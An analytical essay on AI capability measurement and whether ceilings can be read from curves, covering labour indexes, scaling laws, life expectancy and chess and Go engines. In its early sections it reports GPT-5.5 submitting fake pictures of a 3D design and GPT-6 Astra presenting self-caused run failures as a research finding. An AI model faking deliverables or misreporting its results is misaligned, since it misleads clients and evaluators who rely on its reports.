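Not all of this rise comes from better models. The July round used a new set-up in which a second AI agent, playing a demanding client, checked the files against the brief and sent the work back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. However, it attempted only 218 of the projects, because US export controls interrupted the test. If it had failed every project it didn't attempt, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the next-best model's 8.3%. The index therefore shows fairly well what people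 could get done with the best available system, but it is a poor guide to how much the underlying models improved.

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with AI graders. The graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's score nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its design, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the file and inspecting the shape. An AI grader that can't use the software properly will miss this, and it will tend to be least reliable at grading the kinds of work that AI agents do badly.

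The index also gives reason to doubt that the time a project takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI in every field. 新智元 reports that across the index's 23 fields, projects that took people longer were not harder for AI, although in programming they were. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't simply be applied to architecture or animation.

The Remote Labor Index can also be exhausted, because reviewers only decide whether the work is acceptable. An agent that far surpassed the professional would get the same credit as one that just matched them, so the index can't measure progress beyond the level of a competent freelancer.

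### Where the scales disagree

Two models with the same overall index score can have different strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee split the ECI by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many mathematics and software benchmarks the index includes.

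Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the method. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 65%. They may have met mostly the easier requirements, so they weren't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

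The tie did not last when Hong (2026) tested newer versions of both models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The new versions again roughly tie on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. That gap matters to anyone choosing a model for this kind of work, and the ECI did not show it. However, the October version covered only five kinds of task, so an unusually good or bad result on one of them could move the average by several points. None of the six models compared met the employee standard on any task.

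The other model scored higher on a different selection of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some of the biology and cybersecurity tasks. The gap is about six tasks, which might be luck. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that Fable 5.2 is 17 points better at work in general.

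Changes to a test can also hide progress. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its collection because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model masters it, the average score on the remaining tasks can stay flat for years while AI takes over more of the work.

Some critics think time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because Naam extrapolated the horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. Some requests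 at work are also vague or impossible, so not every failure reflects a limit of the model. But these two factors probably don't explain the whole gap, and METR's tasks are tidier than most office work. A horizon of 27 hours is best read as a result about well-specified tasks with checkable answers.

### When a new scale rises and an old test stays flat

If scores on an extended scale keep rising while scores on an old test stay flat, the old test has most likely reached its ceiling. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, points out that Fable 5.2 gained very little over Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks, but he calls its gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important. In Anthropic's figures, Opus 5.5 completed about 21% of the index's freelance projects and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%.

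This inference works only if both tests measure the same ability. If someone who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly gets better at chess, a combined index of the two games will keep rising even though they can no longer improve at tic-tac-toe. The safest way to extend a scale is therefore to keep the task and make it harder. For example, a chess engine can start the game without one of its pieces, and METR adds longer software tasks to shorter ones.

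A rising index can hide a plateau in a field it hardly covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

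If an extended scale also went flat, that would be more informative. Suppose METR's time horizons stalled at 40 hours while many sound, longer tasks remained unsolved. The test's limits would then no longer be a good explanation for the stall. If people had already completed those longer tasks under the same conditions, a task ceiling could not explain it either, so it would have to be a method plateau.

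## Can the height of a ceiling be read off a curve?

Forecasters commonly estimate a ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to the data so far and reading off the level at which it flattens. Such curves often describe finished growth very well, but they rarely give a reliable ceiling while growth is still under way.

### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

The best-known S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. It describes a quantity y that grows at the rate

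dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and y grows almost exponentially. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards 0 and growth stops. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, which on a logistic curve lies at half the ceiling. The solution is

y(t) = x / (1 + x/L), where x = C e^(kt)

Here x is the exponential curve that y would follow without a ceiling, and C is the value of x at time zero. Both logistic curves in this table have the same exponential, which starts at 1 and doubles every year.

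| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.85 | 3.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.0 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 71.9 | 203.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.1 | 505.9 |

When the lower curve is at 5, the other is at 5.24, a difference of 4.7%, although one ceiling is ten times as high as the other. Measurement errors of a few percent would hide this difference. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate k and C from the same data, and slightly slower growth looks much like a slightly lower ceiling.

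Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early points on a sigmoid curve depend strongly on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling. After the inflection point, new points narrow down the ceiling but add little about the growth rate. They also simulated a favourable case, in which the forecaster knows that the process is logistic. The forecaster saw five noisy points from before the inflection point, and the true ceiling was 1. Over 500 runs the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, or 1.04 if the forecaster also knew the growth rate, though a single estimate is far less certain than these averages. The averages also make the method look better than it is, because the forecaster started by assuming that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2. The middle of that range is 1, so a forecaster who learned nothing from the data would have got the right answer.

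*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports a similar result for synthetic data. When the points came from only the early and middle parts of a logistic curve, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide.

Once growth has passed the inflection point, the ceiling is much easier to estimate, provided that the curve is logistic. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. Other S-shaped curves need not be symmetrical, and Sandberg and colleagues draw several that are identical up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights. They also describe a curve that is purely exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even unlimited perfect measurements below that point would not reveal the ceiling. Something like this can happen when a technology spreads first among enthusiasts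 and then among people who behave differently.

Early fits tend to underestimate the ceiling. They usually put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth slows sharply from the start.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided many examples of ceilings estimated from curves. *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting* (2020) fitted logistic curves to national case counts, and warned that the results were questionable because most epidemics were still in their first half. It suggested that predictions become reliable once cases pass a third of the ceiling. That rule is hard to use because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether cases have passed a third of it. The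 paper's own ceilings turned out to be far too low. Another forecast, in July 2020, put the eventual worldwide total at 14.12 million infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

Forecasts of "peak oil" have been failing for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept rising. These forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to believe that oil is finite, but they still could not work out where the ceiling on production was.

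### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

A curve can also flatten without approaching a ceiling. Under diminishing returns, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, but the total may still grow without limit. Here are two invented scores, one with no maximum and one with a ceiling of 40.

| Effort | No ceiling: 10 × log₁₀(effort) | Ceiling of 40: 40 × (1 − 1/√effort) |
|---|---|---|
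| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 27.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 36.0 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 38.7 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 39.6 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 39.9 |

The first ten points on the unlimited score took 9 units of effort, and the last ten took 90,000. On a chart with a linear effort axis, both scores seem to have stopped rising. A logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the effort by ten, shows the difference. The unlimited score gains 10 points at every step, while the other gains 27.4, 8.6, 2.7, 0.9 and then 0.3. This check is useful but not conclusive, because a score that has gained 10 points per step so far may still level off.

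If effort grows exponentially, as when a field's budget doubles every year, the unlimited score rises linearly over time. It goes flat when the budget stops growing, which is easy to mistake for a ceiling. More money or a cheaper method would start it rising again, but no amount of money would lift the other score above 40.

### The constant in language-model scaling laws

AI developers use curves of this kind to decide how large a language model to train. The model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and fitted the formula

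L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is now the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As N and D grow, the second and third terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. E is therefore the formula's estimate of the lowest loss that scaling can reach. Some error will always remain, because even a perfect predictor often can't know which word a writer will choose next.

People call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann's team trained according to its findings. The team estimated E at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, fitted the same formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, so the two estimates differ by about four standard errors. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that they differed because it had averaged the fitting errors over the data points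 instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 points from the Chinchilla data in two ways and got 1.89 and 1.91.

A floor of 1.69 means that a perfect predictor would give the actual next token a probability of about 18%, on geometric average over a text. With a floor of 1.91, the figure is 15%.

The choice of constants affects the estimated headroom much more than the predicted loss. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.92 and the 2024 constants give 1.97, which is less than 3% higher. But the estimated headroom, the loss above the floor that further scaling could remove, falls by about 30%, from 0.23 to 0.16.

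Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found even larger disagreements when they extended such curves further. For four real sets of training runs, they searched for constants that fitted the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Part of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better fitting would not always remove the spread. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

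Even an exact value of E would not give a ceiling on useful skill. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't test anything difficult. Suppose one token in every 1,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding, but its average loss falls by only ln(0.90/0.01)/1,000, or about 0.0045, which is less than a twentieth of the disagreement over E.

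Much of the remaining loss also doesn't reflect a lack of skill. A novelist may call a character Anna or Maria, and even a highly intelligent model can't determine which name comes next. A system that solves problems needs only one correct answer, however many ways there are to word it. Developers can also train a model by rewarding correct answers instead of having it imitate text, and the improvement may not show up in next-word loss.

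E isn't necessarily the task ceiling for predicting text either. It comes from one type of model trained on one body of text, so it includes any error that this type of model can't remove at any size. Part of E may therefore be a method plateau.

### Estimating the best achievable error from labels

For some tasks, researchers can estimate the irreducible error without extending any curve. As with the biased coin, the best strategy in a yes-or-no task is to choose the more probable answer for each case, so

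lowest possible error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the probability that the answer is yes for a given case. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* proposes getting p from people's labels. For example, if 98%, 90% and 60% of labellers say that three pictures show a cat, the smaller shares are 2%, 10% and 40%, and the estimated floor is their average, 17.3%. The calculation doesn't need a trained model, or even the pictures. A hospital could apply it to doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without releasing any patient records.

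By this estimate, an image classifier called the Vision Transformer had reached or nearly reached the limit on some standard benchmarks. But *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that on a yes-or-no version of one benchmark, the picture collection CIFAR-10, the estimated lowest possible error was higher than the classifier's actual error of 0.05%, so the estimate must have been wrong. The labels behind it came from people who saw the pictures only at 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the benchmark's own labels originated from the search terms used to find the full-size originals. People were unsure about small pictures that the classifier still got right, so the estimate reflected the limits of human eyesight rather than those of the task.

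Too few labels cause the opposite error. With one label per picture, the smaller share is always zero, so the estimated floor is also zero. Ushio and colleagues prove that with about 50 labels per picture, this effect can lower the CIFAR-10 estimate by at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier guarantee allowed an error of 55.7 points.

They also offer a correction for distorted labels, which adjusts the labellers' probabilities to fit known answers while keeping the cases in the same order. With enough data, this gives the right floor as long as the labellers ranked the cases correctly from least to most likely. Matching the overall frequencies is not enough. If half the pictures show cats, a labeller who answers "50%" every time matches the frequencies, but the resulting floor would be 50% even if every cat were obvious.

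### How announced ceilings have fared

Researchers have been announcing limits on human life expectancy for about a century. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated how far death rates could fall at each age and calculated a maximum of 64.75 years. Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* (2020) points out that women in New Zealand had already passed this limit when he published it. Dublin had no data for New Zealand, and he explicitly assumed no radical innovations. His figure was at best an estimate of what the methods of his time could achieve.

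Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, collected many such limits and found that life expectancy had passed them, on average, five years after publication. Women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen in an almost straight line for 160 years, by nearly three months a year, from about 45 in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. Oeppen and Vaupel argued that this record would rise more slowly if a maximum were near, and they saw no slowdown. If the trend continued, they wrote, the record would reach 100 in about six decades.

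One of the limits on their list came from the public-health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues, who wrote in 1990 that remaining life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 years without major breakthroughs against ageing itself. Japanese women passed that figure in 1996. But Olshansky had also predicted that gains would slow, and in 2024 he and his colleagues tested that prediction on data for 1990 to 2019 from Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, improvement had slowed in almost all of them, with South Korea and Hong Kong as exceptions.

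University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* puts the average gain in the longest-lived populations at six and a half years since 1990. Over 29 years that is about 2.7 months a year, not far below the pace at which record life expectancy used to rise. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on whether gains shrank within the period. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) supports this with data from 450 regions of Western Europe. Women's average annual gain there fell from about 72 days between 1992 and the mid-2000s to 35 days in 2018–2019, and men's fell from about 100 days to 55.

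The slowdown was much weaker in the regions where people lived longest, which suggests that other regions still have room to improve. But women's life expectancy in the record-holding regions rose by only about 49 days a year, compared with 89 days on Oeppen and Vaupel's trend line for the leading country.

Part of the slowdown in life expectancy gains comes from a real ceiling. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) compared people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Among those born from 1900 to 1938, the highest life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. For those born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years. Some of these methods had underestimated earlier gains, but not by enough to explain the whole difference. In Switzerland, deaths before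 the age of five accounted for 54% of the slowdown. So few young children now die that saving the rest would add little to average life expectancy.

Slowing ageing would be a different source of gains, and we can learn little about it from past data. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace of gains has always depended on their source, and that fighting heart disease brought slower gains than fighting infections had. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair adds that no measures to slow ageing were in use during the years Olshansky studied, so the data from those years can't show whether such measures would work. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". His warning of slower gains has held up better than the numerical limits, and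 a record life expectancy of 100 by the early 2060s now looks unlikely.

A widespread halt in AI benchmark scores turned out to be mostly a problem with the tests. The AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, examined more than 50 benchmarks and found minimal progress on most of them in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports that the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the next year. Vanessa Parli of Stanford concluded that the field needed newer and more comprehensive tests. Her diagnosis held up, as newer tests later showed large gains, including the growth in METR's time horizons.

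Smaller gains from larger models do not by themselves show that AI scaling has hit a wall, though many commentators drew that conclusion in November 2024, when news reports said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting smaller gains than they had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. But gains are expected to shrink even without a wall. Under the Chinchilla formula with its 2024 constants, each tenfold increase in computing power, split evenly between a larger model and more data, removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each increase brings a smaller improvement than the last.

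Developers then relied more on rewarding models for correct answers and on letting them reason at length before replying. By September 2026 the best model could solve almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. The reports may have been right about pre-training, but the wider claim was wrong because diminishing returns from one method don't amount to a limit on AI as a whole.

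## Have computers reached the ceiling in chess and other board games?

Computers have proved what perfect play achieves in a few board games, so the ceiling in those games is known and doesn't have to be estimated from a curve. Chess and Go are too large for such a proof, but chess engines, the programs that analyse and play chess, show several signs of being close to the ceiling. The strongest Go programs also play far better than people, yet they have lost to opponents that an amateur can beat.

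### Games with a proved ceiling

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, completing a project begun in 1989. Some of their programs worked backward from the end of the game, starting with one-piece positions, where the winner is obvious, then working out the result of every position with two pieces, three, and so on up to ten. This works because play from any position eventually leads to either a position with fewer pieces or a repetition, which is a draw. Other programs searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached this table of 39 trillion known results.

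The forward search could skip most positions. To prove that White can avoid losing, a program has to consider every move Black might make, but only one adequate reply to each. With such shortcuts, the computers had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 tournament openings.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw with perfect play. Takizawa listed the nearly three million positions that can arise after ten moves and chose 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would settle the whole game. A computer cluster then confirmed every prediction by solving about 1.5 billion later positions.

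For chess, similar tables give the result of every position with up to seven pieces, so a program can play those endgames perfectly by looking up its moves. The full game has somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and nobody has solved it. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a version on a five-by-five board is a draw, and the proof is short enough for a person to check. The paper also reports positions that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, evaluated incorrectly.

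"Solved" can mean three things. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also know a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, and strongly solved if we know the result of every possible position. Checkers and Othello are weakly solved, and chess endgames with up to seven pieces are strongly solved.

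A weak solution of a drawn game provides a program that never loses. No program could do better against a perfect opponent, but most opponents make mistakes, and the proof does not guarantee that the program will exploit them. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their proof may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing move, and Takizawa says the same of his Othello program. He suggests calling the harder task of building a program that always makes the best move "semi-strong solving".

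In checkers, too, people had little room to improve. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, the world champion Marion Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. A perfect program could hardly have lost less often, although it might have won more games.

### How ratings treat draws

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a relative scale in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is Δ points higher, that player's expected score per game is

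E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

and a known score gives the rating difference:

Δ = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E))

Equal players each score 50%. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a score of 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%.

Draws push scores towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between ratings. If the stronger player never loses, the share of drawn games determines the rating lead.

| Games drawn | Stronger player's score | Rating lead |
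|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 99% | 50.5% | 3 |

Most experts believe that chess, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, even a perfect player can't force a win, and an engine that draws 90% of its games against that player and loses the rest is only 35 rating points behind. Ratings would then have a ceiling, and its distance above current engines would depend on how often they make a losing mistake.

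### Signs that chess engines are close to it

The computer-chess website rebel13.nl reported in October 2021 that top engines often drew 80–90% of their games with one another. It also measured how much engines gain from extra thinking time by having each one play a copy of itself that had twice as long per move. Some of the gains, in Elo points, are listed below.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draws at 8 against 16 seconds |
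|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89.2% |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 91.9% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 75.6% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 68.6% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44.0% |

Four doublings of thinking time gained Fruit, the weakest engine in the table, 471 points, but gained Stockfish 14 only 112. As engines got stronger or had more time, gains mostly shrank and draws mostly became more common, which one would expect near a ceiling. Engines have improved since 2021, so the gains for today's best engines are probably even smaller.

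Neither pattern proves that play is nearly perfect. A copy of an engine has the same blind spots as the original and will often fail to punish its mistakes. A player can also make several slightly inferior moves and still draw. Stockfish 14 was still beatable in 2021. With one second per move, it scored only 33.2% against itself with 16 seconds, so rebel13.nl concluded that there was plenty of room for improvement.

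An earlier prediction of a ceiling in chess was wrong. In the 1990s some people said that all games between top engines would be draws once the engines could look 14 plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player). By 2021 Stockfish searched more than 28 plies deep on average on a single processor core, and some games still had a winner.

Adding up the shrinking gains doesn't give a reliable ceiling either. Komodo Dragon's gain fell by an average of about 23% with each doubling. If that continued forever, all further doublings together would add only about 80 points. But shrinking gains can also add up without limit, and four measurements are too few to tell which pattern these gains follow.

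Even a reliable total would apply only to one engine's method. Stockfish 11 judged positions by rules that people had written. Stockfish 14, which used a small neural network, was rated about 200 points higher. Other changes contributed to that gain, but the network shows that more thinking time was not the only source of progress.

### Regan's upper bound

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, tries to bound the rating of perfect play without extrapolating from a curve. His University at Buffalo lecture notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), define a player as "top-class" if it can expect to score at least 25% against every possible opponent. An engine could meet this standard by drawing half its games and losing the rest.

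If an engine is top-class, no opponent can expect to score more than 75% against it. Under the Elo formula, a 75% score corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points, which Regan rounds to 200. He thinks it plausible that the best engines are top-class on ordinary hardware with two hours per game and 30 extra seconds per move. If so, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17, which puts the limit in the 3800s. Regan treats 3500 to 4000 as the reasonable range for the rating of perfect play.

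The bound depends on the 25% premise, which is a judgement rather than a measurement because nobody can test an engine against every possible opponent. If the engine could be sure of only 10%, the cap would be 382 points above it, and if it could be sure of 40%, the cap would be 70 points above it. Regan also requires the engine to vary its moves at random. If it always gave the same reply in the same position, an opponent could prepare one winning game and repeat it every time.

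Regan then checked this range against records of real games. He plotted players' ratings against how often they played the engine's top choice of move, and extended the line to 100% agreement, which gave a rating above 5000. But in his analysis leading engines agree on the best move only about 75% of the time, so he considers the rating at 75% agreement more plausible, and that lies within his range. Extending a line based on the average size of players' errors, with data from the second half of 2024, gave a rating of 3193 for a player with no errors, well below the range.

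Regan warns against trusting either result. The engine that judged the moves ran with time and depth limits that reduced its strength to about 3100–3200, so a move it counts as a mistake may be better than its own choice. He says his data can distinguish levels of play up to about 3100, and that any higher estimate needs other evidence. His measurements are usually good enough to tell people from computers, but they can't confirm a ceiling near 3800.

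Others have reached similar figures by rougher methods. Quisinsky, in *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!*, puts the maximum at 3750–3800 when games start from balanced openings. He notes that the best engine scores about 83.5% against the others, and estimates that a perfect engine would score 92.5%, because weaker engines would still draw some games. By the Elo formula, that improvement would add about 155 points, raising an engine from 3575 to 3730, slightly below his range.

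In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that a strong enough player can always steer a chess game to a draw, and estimates that this happens at around 4000 Elo. This is a reason to think a ceiling exists, but not a reason to place it at 4000 rather than 3700 or 4500.

### How the usual test hides progress

Part of the plateau comes from starting every game in an even position. A slightly better engine gains nothing from its extra skill if both engines can hold the draw. Tournament organisers therefore use unbalanced openings, in which one side starts with an advantage that may or may not be enough to win. The engines play each opening twice and swap sides, so neither benefits overall.

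Suppose engine A beats engine B in 4% of games from balanced openings and draws the rest. A scores 52%, a lead of 14 Elo points. From unbalanced openings, A might win 70% of the games in which it has the favoured side, and B might win 50% of the games in which it does, with the rest drawn. A would then average 55%, a lead of 35 points. The measured gap would be two and a half times as large, even though neither engine had changed.

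Engines can be tested further by making them start with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network, has special versions for these "odds" games against people. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, one version played 31 classical games without one of its rooks in November 2025. It won 18, drew eight and lost five, even though its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move and it played at blitz speed, which allows only a few minutes per player. The opponents' average rating was 2166, and Leela's score corresponds to a rating of 2321. Many of the opponents were young and may have been stronger than their ratings suggested.

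A player who starts without a rook should lose to perfect play, so the best possible score in this test depends on the opponent. It would be close to zero against a perfect player, but it is at least 71% against strong amateurs and masters, because Leela achieved that. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some who lost had an accuracy above 90%.

Leela also played blitz without its queen against opponents who gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds versions on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat it over 30 consecutive games. After about 300 games, Leela was scoring more than 86% against grandmasters and international masters (the title below grandmaster), so he gave its opponents an extra second per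 move. Of the players who then tried, only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20 points to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 25–32. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse as its opponents get more time.

Odds play has improved quickly. Playing without a knight, an older engine, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that a new Leela network with the same handicap won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in 2024. Komodo Dragon scored 33% and Leela 83%, a difference of about 400 Elo points, although the opponents were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial. Kaufman expects odds play to keep improving much faster than standard chess can.

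Leela's developers trained the 2024 network on games against a program that imitates strong human players, so the network learned to create problems that people solve badly. Engines can still improve a lot at this, but it is a different skill from finding the best move against a perfect opponent. The rapid gains in odds chess therefore don't show that engines are getting closer to perfect chess, and they are consistent with flat ratings in standard chess.

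Go players also use handicaps, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that his win in the second game was the first by a professional in an official game against KataGo. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026), Shin began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5. He had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

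Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but the match suggests that KataGo, at that speed, is about two stones better than the best human. An even match could have shown only that it is better. Neither kind of match shows how far KataGo is from perfect play.

### Why perfect play may not earn the highest rating

In an even chess position, many moves usually preserve the draw. Some make the game difficult for the opponent, while others give up some advantage but not enough to lose. A player who cares only about avoiding theoretical mistakes might choose among these moves at random. Such a player would never lose from an even position, but would often end up in passive positions where weaker opponents could easily hold a draw.

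A trap-setter may instead choose a move that loses against the best reply if most opponents are unlikely to find that reply. Here are invented results for both players against the same group of good but fallible engines.

| Player | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Rating above the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids every theoretical mistake | 20% | 80% | 0% | 60% | 70 |
| Sets risky traps | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 191 |

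The trap-setter's rating is 121 points higher, although it can never beat the flawless player from an even position. A single rating per player can't represent both facts. As the programmer H. G. Muller wrote in reply to Quisinsky, "Perfect Chess might not give you the highest rating."

In an experiment from the same discussion, versions of Stockfish played weaker copies of themselves. Stockfish 10 exploited its weaker copies better than Stockfish 11 exploited its own, and got a higher rating from those games. But when the two versions played each other with equal resources, Stockfish 11 won.

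Regan's cap therefore applies most directly to a rating earned against the top-class engine. A player who collected points from weaker opponents might exceed it. A flawless player who always chose the drawing move that was hardest for the opponent to answer would probably rate much higher than one who chose among drawing moves at random. The rating of perfect play depends on which perfect player is meant and which opponents it faces.

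### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go has no comparable problem with draws, because the scoring usually includes a half-point that makes a tie impossible. On a small nine-by-nine board, the best programs' evaluations have partly settled. KataGo's analysis of openings grew by about 70% in a 2026 update, and *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the great majority of lines previously rated as draws kept that rating, while the evaluations of some other lines changed a lot. On the full 19-by-19 board, researchers found a much larger weakness.

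Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an "adversary", a program designed only to beat KataGo. It learned which moves led to wins by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97% of games against the 2022 version, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than the 64 or so it needs to play better than any human. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs.

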